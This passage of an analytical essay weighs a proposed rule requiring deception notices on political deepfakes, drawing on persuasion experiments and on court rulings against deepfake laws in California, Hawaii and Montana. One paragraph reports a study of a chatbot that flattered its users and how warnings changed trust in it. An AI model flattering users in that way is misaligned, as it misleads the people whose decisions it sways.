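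A study by the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation came closer to isolating the effect of the label by adding AI disclaimers to a mix of real and fake videos. Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds* reported that viewers became more skeptical of the message even when the ad contained no AI content. The association has an interest in this result because it has argued for narrower disclosure rules, but the result agrees with the university study.

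Both results support Castro's claim that labels can penalize honest ads, but they give less support to his opposition to labels. A campaign that expects an AI label to damage its own candidate has a reason not to make a deceptive deepfake, which is partly what supporters of labels want. Participants from both parties in the New York University study also preferred disclaimers on any ad that used AI, even harmlessly. The reported results do not test the predictions that unlabeled ads will gain credibility and that people will eventually ignore the notices.

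Labels seem to have less effect on whether people accept an argument. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) describes a randomized experiment in which about 1,500 Americans read messages about public policy. The researchers told some participants that AI had written the message and others that a person had. Nearly 95 percent believed what they were told, but the AI label did not significantly change how persuasive the messages were.

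*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reported a similar result for chatbots. After people discussed a policy with a chatbot that tried to persuade them, their support rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and by 13.1 points with one. Almost 98 percent of those who saw the label remembered it, so they had not missed it. The researchers could rule out an effect of the label larger than 3.7 points in either direction. But people were less persuaded when the notice disclosed the chatbot's intent to persuade them. That supports Castro's view that a notice should warn about what might mislead people rather than the technology behind it.

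Another experiment supports his view less. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested warnings on a chatbot that flattered its users. A basic AI notice had no significant effect on how people saw the chatbot. Warnings that mentioned the flattery made people trust it a little less, but had limited effect on whether its advice influenced them.

None of these persuasion experiments involved a fake recording of a politician, so they don't show whether viewers disregard such a recording once they learn it is fake. An argument for a tax cut is equally good or bad whoever wrote it, so readers have little reason to discount it on learning that AI did. But a video of a candidate insulting veterans is persuasive only as evidence that the candidate did so, and a viewer who learns that it is fake should disregard it.

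### Half of 78 deepfakes

Castro's claim that AI use is a poor sign of deception is better supported. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, reviewed every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in elections worldwide in 2024. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they reported that 39 of the cases showed no deceptive intent. These included parodies, chatbots that gave wrong answers, and a California candidate with laryngitis who used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. Of the 22 cases in which candidates or their supporters used AI for campaigning, 19 seemed meant to improve the material, not to mislead.

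Kapoor and Narayanan then estimated that each of the 39 deceptive cases could have been made without AI for no more than a few hundred dollars, by hiring a voice actor or a video editor, for example. They also cited a News Literacy Project count in which misinformation about the 2024 US election used simpler fakes seven times as often as AI, so a rule limited to AI would miss most of that material.

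The exact share of harmless uses deserves less weight, because the two researchers had to judge intent themselves and the database recorded only cases that someone noticed. It also included a video with a hired actor that WIRED had mistaken for AI. A New York University archive contained just 71 examples of AI election content, and Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025), in *When it comes to understanding AI’s impact on elections*, warned that the data were too limited for firm conclusions. But the missing cases probably support Castro's argument, because nobody adds a photo with a brightened background to a database of election deepfakes. The deceptive share of all ads that use AI is therefore likely to be well below half.

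The review is weaker evidence about AI's future effects because it covers 2024, before the openly AI-made attack ads of the 2026 campaign. Also, a few hundred dollars per video is a small cost until it is multiplied across hundreds of versions, each aimed at a different group of voters.

### Castro's own notice

Much of the case against AI labels also applies to the deception disclosure that Castro recommends. Voters can overlook "This video has been manipulated" as easily as an AI label, and a labeled fake may still humiliate its target. But the disclosure would not make honest ads look suspect, because they would not have to carry it, and it tells viewers not to believe what they see.

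An ad by Mike Collins, a Republican congressman from Georgia seeking Jon Ossoff's US Senate seat, used fake audio of Ossoff and disclosed that it was fake. Castro's rule would allow such an ad if the disclosure was clear and conspicuous. If Georgians reacted like the participants in the New York University study, the notice would have hurt Collins more than Ossoff. But those participants were judging fictional candidates, while many Georgia voters already had firm opinions about Ossoff. Some may have known the voice was fake and still thought it expressed his real views.

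People can also remove a disclosure once an ad is online. Lisinska and Castro noted that visible watermarks are easy to remove, and a supporter can just as easily cut the notice from a campaign's video before reposting it. The campaign would have obeyed Castro's rule, which would not apply to the supporter as a private individual.

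## Would Castro's proposed rule survive a free speech challenge?

No court has ruled on Castro's proposal, so the best guide to its chances is how judges have treated state election deepfake laws. Most have ruled against the states. Since August 2025, federal judges have blocked two laws in California, one in Hawaii and one in Montana, though the Montana ruling applies only to one political committee and its treasurer. Minnesota's ban is still in force, but the court that left it in place did not decide whether it is constitutional.

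### California's two laws

Both California laws date from September 2024. AB 2655 required social media companies to remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported close to an election. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reported that Judge John Mendez ruled for X, other platforms and several content creators on August 5, 2025. He relied on Section 230 and did not address the free speech arguments, according to The Washington Stand, a news site run by a conservative advocacy group. The decision does not threaten Castro's proposed rule, which would impose no requirements on platforms.

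AB 2839 matters more here because it applied to the people who post deepfakes. It covered digitally created or altered media that a reasonable person would think was authentic, if it showed a candidate doing or saying something that never happened and was likely to harm the candidate's reputation or chances of winning. It also covered fakes of election officials and voting equipment that could undermine confidence in an election's result. Anyone who received such media could sue, even over a repost, and satirists had to label their work.

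Christopher Kohls, who makes parody videos under the name Mr. Reagan, sued on the day Newsom signed AB 2839. He objected that anyone who saw his AI videos could sue him between 120 days before an election and 60 days after it, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024). Two weeks later, Mendez suspended most of the law, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel", the Associated Press (2024) reported. He made the suspension permanent on August 29, 2025, in the *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California.

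Mendez accepted that California has a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes. But he found the law singled out speech about candidates and elections, and gave broadcasters, websites and candidates posting about themselves easier rules than everyone else. It also punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not ones that flattered one, which he called, quoting the Supreme Court, the "essence of viewpoint discrimination". The law therefore had to pass strict scrutiny.

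California compared AB 2839 to laws against defamation and fraud, which the First Amendment has long allowed. Mendez answered that those laws generally require actual harm, while AB 2839 required only that harm be "reasonably likely". He added that an intent to deceive voters was not enough, because the Supreme Court had protected even deliberate lies in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012).

He also thought the state had less restrictive options. It could enforce existing laws, such as defamation law, limit lawsuits to candidates who had actually been harmed, or ban only false statements about matters like when and where to vote. Fact-checking could also help. Mendez (2025), in *Kohls v. Bonta*, also found the law unconstitutionally vague.

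### Hawaii and Montana

Hawaii's Act 191 was closer to Castro's rule because distributors could avoid liability by adding a notice. The notice had to tell viewers that the media had been manipulated and showed something that did not happen. On a video, it had to stay on screen throughout, in letters at least as large as any other text. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* set out these terms. The law applied to election advertisements, broadly defined, from February each election year until the general election. It punished distributors who recklessly disregarded the risk that a fake would harm a candidate or change how people voted.

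The Babylon Bee, a satire site, and Dawn O'Brien, a Honolulu resident who posts political satire, challenged the law. Judge Shanlyn Park struck it down on January 30, 2026, in *Babylon Bee v. Lopez*. Like Mendez, she accepted the state's interest but found less restrictive ways to serve it, including rebuttals and public education. Hawaii conceded that much of the speech it had restricted was already defamation, which suggested to Park that existing law could deal with it. She also found the act vague because speakers and officials would have to guess how much risk a fake posed.

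Park's handling of the evidence is open to question. The state's expert testified that deepfakes can spread too quickly for corrections to work, the plaintiffs' expert disagreed, and Park decided the point without a trial. But Hawaii had to prove that the alternatives would fail. Its own expert agreed that better media literacy helps people spot deepfakes and objected mainly to the cost.

Montana's 2025 law resembles Castro's rule most closely. It applies only to people acting in "an official election capacity", which it doesn't define, and exempts satire and the platforms that carry ads. For 60 days before voting starts, the people it covers must put a notice on AI-generated or synthetic media made to injure the reputation of a candidate or party "or otherwise deceive a voter". The plaintiffs' lawyers, Monforton and Schulman (2026), pointed out in *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion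 for Preliminary Injunction* that a speaker can be liable for mere negligence. Candidates and parties can sue for up to $10,000 without proving any loss, and violations can eventually lead to felony charges.

The plaintiffs were Dan Bartel, a former Republican legislator, and his committee, Accountability in State Government. Two of their mailers showed candidates with pride flags and pronoun pins. A third showed a candidate holding a gas pump that spewed dollar bills, with the price listed as "Arm" and "Leg". Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute noted that the state's regulator did not concede the mailers were satire until the day before the hearing.

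Judge Susan Watters ruled for the plaintiffs on September 16, 2026. According to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, she held that the regulator's promise to dismiss the complaints did not end the case, and that the law restricts speech based on its content and viewpoint. She accepted the state's interest in protecting elections but found the law too broad to pass strict scrutiny.

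Her order is a preliminary injunction based on the plaintiffs' likelihood of winning, not a final judgment. Lutey (2026) reported in *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* that it stops the regulator and the attorney general from enforcing the law against ads by Bartel and his committee. Montana can still enforce the law against everyone else. Watters limited the order this way because *Trump v. CASA*, a 2025 Supreme Court decision, restricts judges' power to protect people who are not parties to a case.

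These are all trial court decisions. Monforton and Schulman wrote in July 2026 that only the California and Hawaii courts had addressed whether laws against political deepfakes violate the First Amendment, which means no appeals court had by then. AI Challenge Watch listed no appeal of the Montana order as of September 21.

In February 2026 the Eighth Circuit appeals court left Minnesota's ban, which applies even to labeled fakes, in force after a challenge. It based its ruling on the challengers' delay and on standing, the requirement that a plaintiff face a real enough threat to sue. The ruling is therefore little help in predicting whether a milder law like Castro's would survive.

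### Castro's rule beside the three laws

The comparison below is analysis, since none of the judges considered Castro's proposal.

| | Castro's rule | California AB 2839 | Hawaii Act 191 | Montana's law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Campaigns and other political organizations | Almost anyone | Almost anyone, with exemptions for broadcasters and some other carriers | People in "an official election capacity" |
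| State of mind | Knowledge | Malice | Recklessness | Negligence is enough |
| Fakes of candidates | Those meant to hurt a candidate | Those likely to hurt a candidate | Those that risk hurting a candidate or changing votes | Those meant to injure a candidate or party, or otherwise deceive a voter |
| Role of the notice | Avoids liability | Required on parody | Avoids liability | Avoids liability |
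| Private lawsuits | By candidates | By any recipient | Allowed | By candidates and parties |

Castro's rule would not apply to most of the plaintiffs in these cases. Kohls and O'Brien are individuals, and The Babylon Bee is a satire site, so none of them would normally count as a political organization. Bartel's committee would count as one. It could argue, as it did in Montana, that its mailers were obvious jokes, but Castro's rule has no separate exemption for satire by political groups.

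Limiting the rule to political organizations might also count against it. Mendez and Park both objected to laws that treated some speakers more strictly than others, and Castro's rule would make a party label a video that a private citizen could post without a notice. A state could reply that election law often puts special duties on political committees, and that the distinction protects the speakers with the least money and legal help. That reply is reasonable, but a similar limit did not save the Montana law, which applied only to people with an official role in elections.

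Castro's knowledge requirement is clearly better than Montana's negligence standard. It also avoids much of the vagueness that Park criticized, since a campaign would not have to estimate how voters might react to a fake. But after *Alvarez*, a lie does not lose First Amendment protection just because a campaign told it on purpose.

Letting only candidates sue would at least partly fix another of the faults Mendez found. He suggested limiting lawsuits to candidates "actually harmed by unprotected false speech", but Castro's rule doesn't seem to require harm. Requiring proof of harm would bring the rule closer to defamation law. It would also slow enforcement, because a candidate can hardly prove before election day that a fake cost her votes. Castro wants courts to stop illegal ads before people vote, but an order to stop political speech before a full trial is among the hardest restrictions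 to justify under the First Amendment.

Because Castro's rule is technology-neutral, a challenger couldn't say that the state had ignored equally misleading fakes made without AI. But it would restrict more speech than a law limited to AI, and would do so all year. That makes it more vulnerable to Mendez's main objection to AB 2839, which was that the law covered too much protected speech.

### Fakes that hurt and fakes that flatter

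Castro's rule is probably weakest in that it applies only to fakes meant to hurt a candidate. Mendez rejected the same kind of limit in AB 2839. Defamation law also punishes only damaging falsehoods, but he did not think this similarity saved AB 2839, because the statute went well beyond defamation.

Watters also found viewpoint discrimination, even though Montana's law was less one-sided than Castro's rule. Its reference to media that would "otherwise deceive a voter" could cover a flattering fake. But MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026) described it as a law about negative ads. The finding of viewpoint discrimination probably stems from the law's separate mention of media meant to injure a candidate's or party's reputation.

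A legislature could fix this by covering any fake that deceives voters about what a person said or did, whichever candidate it helps. The version Lisinska and Castro published in December 2024 covered media that could "mislead voters", so it is safer in this respect than the one Castro took to Alaska. California's 2019 election law is safer too, and its actual malice standard and limits on who can sue avoid several of AB 2839's other faults.

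But even a viewpoint-neutral rule would regulate speech because of its subject, so strict scrutiny would still apply. Hawaii's law covered anything that risked changing votes, including in a candidate's favor, and Park struck it down because it discriminated by content and speaker. Viewpoint neutrality is therefore necessary for Castro's rule to survive, but it may not be enough.

### Is a required notice compelled speech?

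Castro's preference for a warning about deception over an AI label does not solve the constitutional problem. Hawaii's notice already warned of deception by telling viewers that the events shown did not occur. Park still held that it would "impermissibly alter the content, intended effect, and message" of the plaintiffs' speech (quoted by ActsSocial). Mendez wrote that AB 2839 both censored and compelled speech, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025).

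These objections are strongest for satire, because a notice can ruin a joke. They are weaker for a campaign that wants voters to believe a fake is real, because the notice spoils only the deception. Janet Ellis, a Democratic state senator who sponsored Montana's law, defended it similarly, saying it did not prohibit the ads and "just requires disclosure", according to KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court* (2026). Bartel's complaint treated the disclosure requirement as a violation in itself, according to Drew's *Digitally altered political mailers spur lawsuit over Montana AI law*.

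The form of the notice also matters. In 2024 Mendez objected to the size of the label that AB 2839 required on parodies, and The Washington Stand reported that he considered it compelled speech. Castro asks only for a "clear and conspicuous" notice, so a state could adopt his rule without copying the large type required by California and Hawaii. The state would still have to set a minimum size so that campaigns would know how to comply.

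### Two views of what the law allows

Clay Calvert, a First Amendment scholar writing for the American Enterprise Institute, welcomed the Hawaii decision. In *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, Calvert (2026) argued that states should answer deepfakes with fact-checking, public education and speech of their own, and that lawmakers must leave room for satire. He cited the Supreme Court's 1988 decision protecting a Hustler magazine parody that portrayed the preacher Jerry Falwell as a drunk who had lost his virginity to his mother.

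Calvert does not discuss Castro's rule, and his point about satire applies less to it than to Hawaii's law. Castro's rule would allow O'Brien to post the AI images she planned, which show Donald Trump endorsing Hawaii's Democratic governor. The Falwell case also involved an ad that nobody would have taken for fact, so it is weaker support for a party committee that wants viewers to think its fake is genuine.

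His argument about rebuttals is a bigger threat to his rule, because a judge who thinks fact-checking is enough can strike down almost any disclosure law. But the classic statement of the doctrine, which Calvert quotes, recommends more speech only "if there be time" to expose the falsehood. A campaign that releases a convincing fake the night before an election leaves very little time to expose it. Judges could reasonably treat such a fake differently from one released in June, although Castro's rule covers both.

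Some scholars think a narrow disclosure law can survive a free speech challenge. Erwin Chemerinsky defended California's 2019 law by arguing that the Constitution does not protect defamatory lies told with actual malice, and his argument applies to much of what Castro would regulate. Richard Hasen, an election law scholar at UCLA, has argued that courts should uphold a requirement to label altered political media because it helps voters tell what is real without suppressing speech.

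Supporters of Castro's rule can also point to *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010). The Supreme Court struck down limits on corporate political spending but upheld, by eight votes to one and under a less demanding test than strict scrutiny, a requirement that political ads say who paid for them. If courts treated a deception disclosure like a "paid for by" line, Castro's rule would have a good chance of surviving. The analogy is useful but far from decisive, because a notice that the footage is fake contradicts the ad in a way that naming its sponsor does not.

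Eugene Volokh, a legal scholar whose work Mendez cited, thinks that states have more room to punish lies about election procedures, but that lies about election campaigns should be "categorically immune from liability". On this view, Castro's rule targets the wrong lies. It would cover a fake of a candidate insulting veterans, but not a fake election official giving the wrong voting date, which a state could ban with less legal risk.

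As Castro worded it, the rule would probably lose before a judge who followed Mendez or Watters, because it doesn't require a notice on flattering fakes. A version that did would be more likely to survive than any of the laws these judges blocked, though it could still fail if a court decided that fact-checking was enough. Alaska, where Castro proposed the rule, is in the Ninth Circuit with California, Hawaii and Montana, so a decision by that appeals court on any of those three states' laws would also bind federal trial judges in Alaska.
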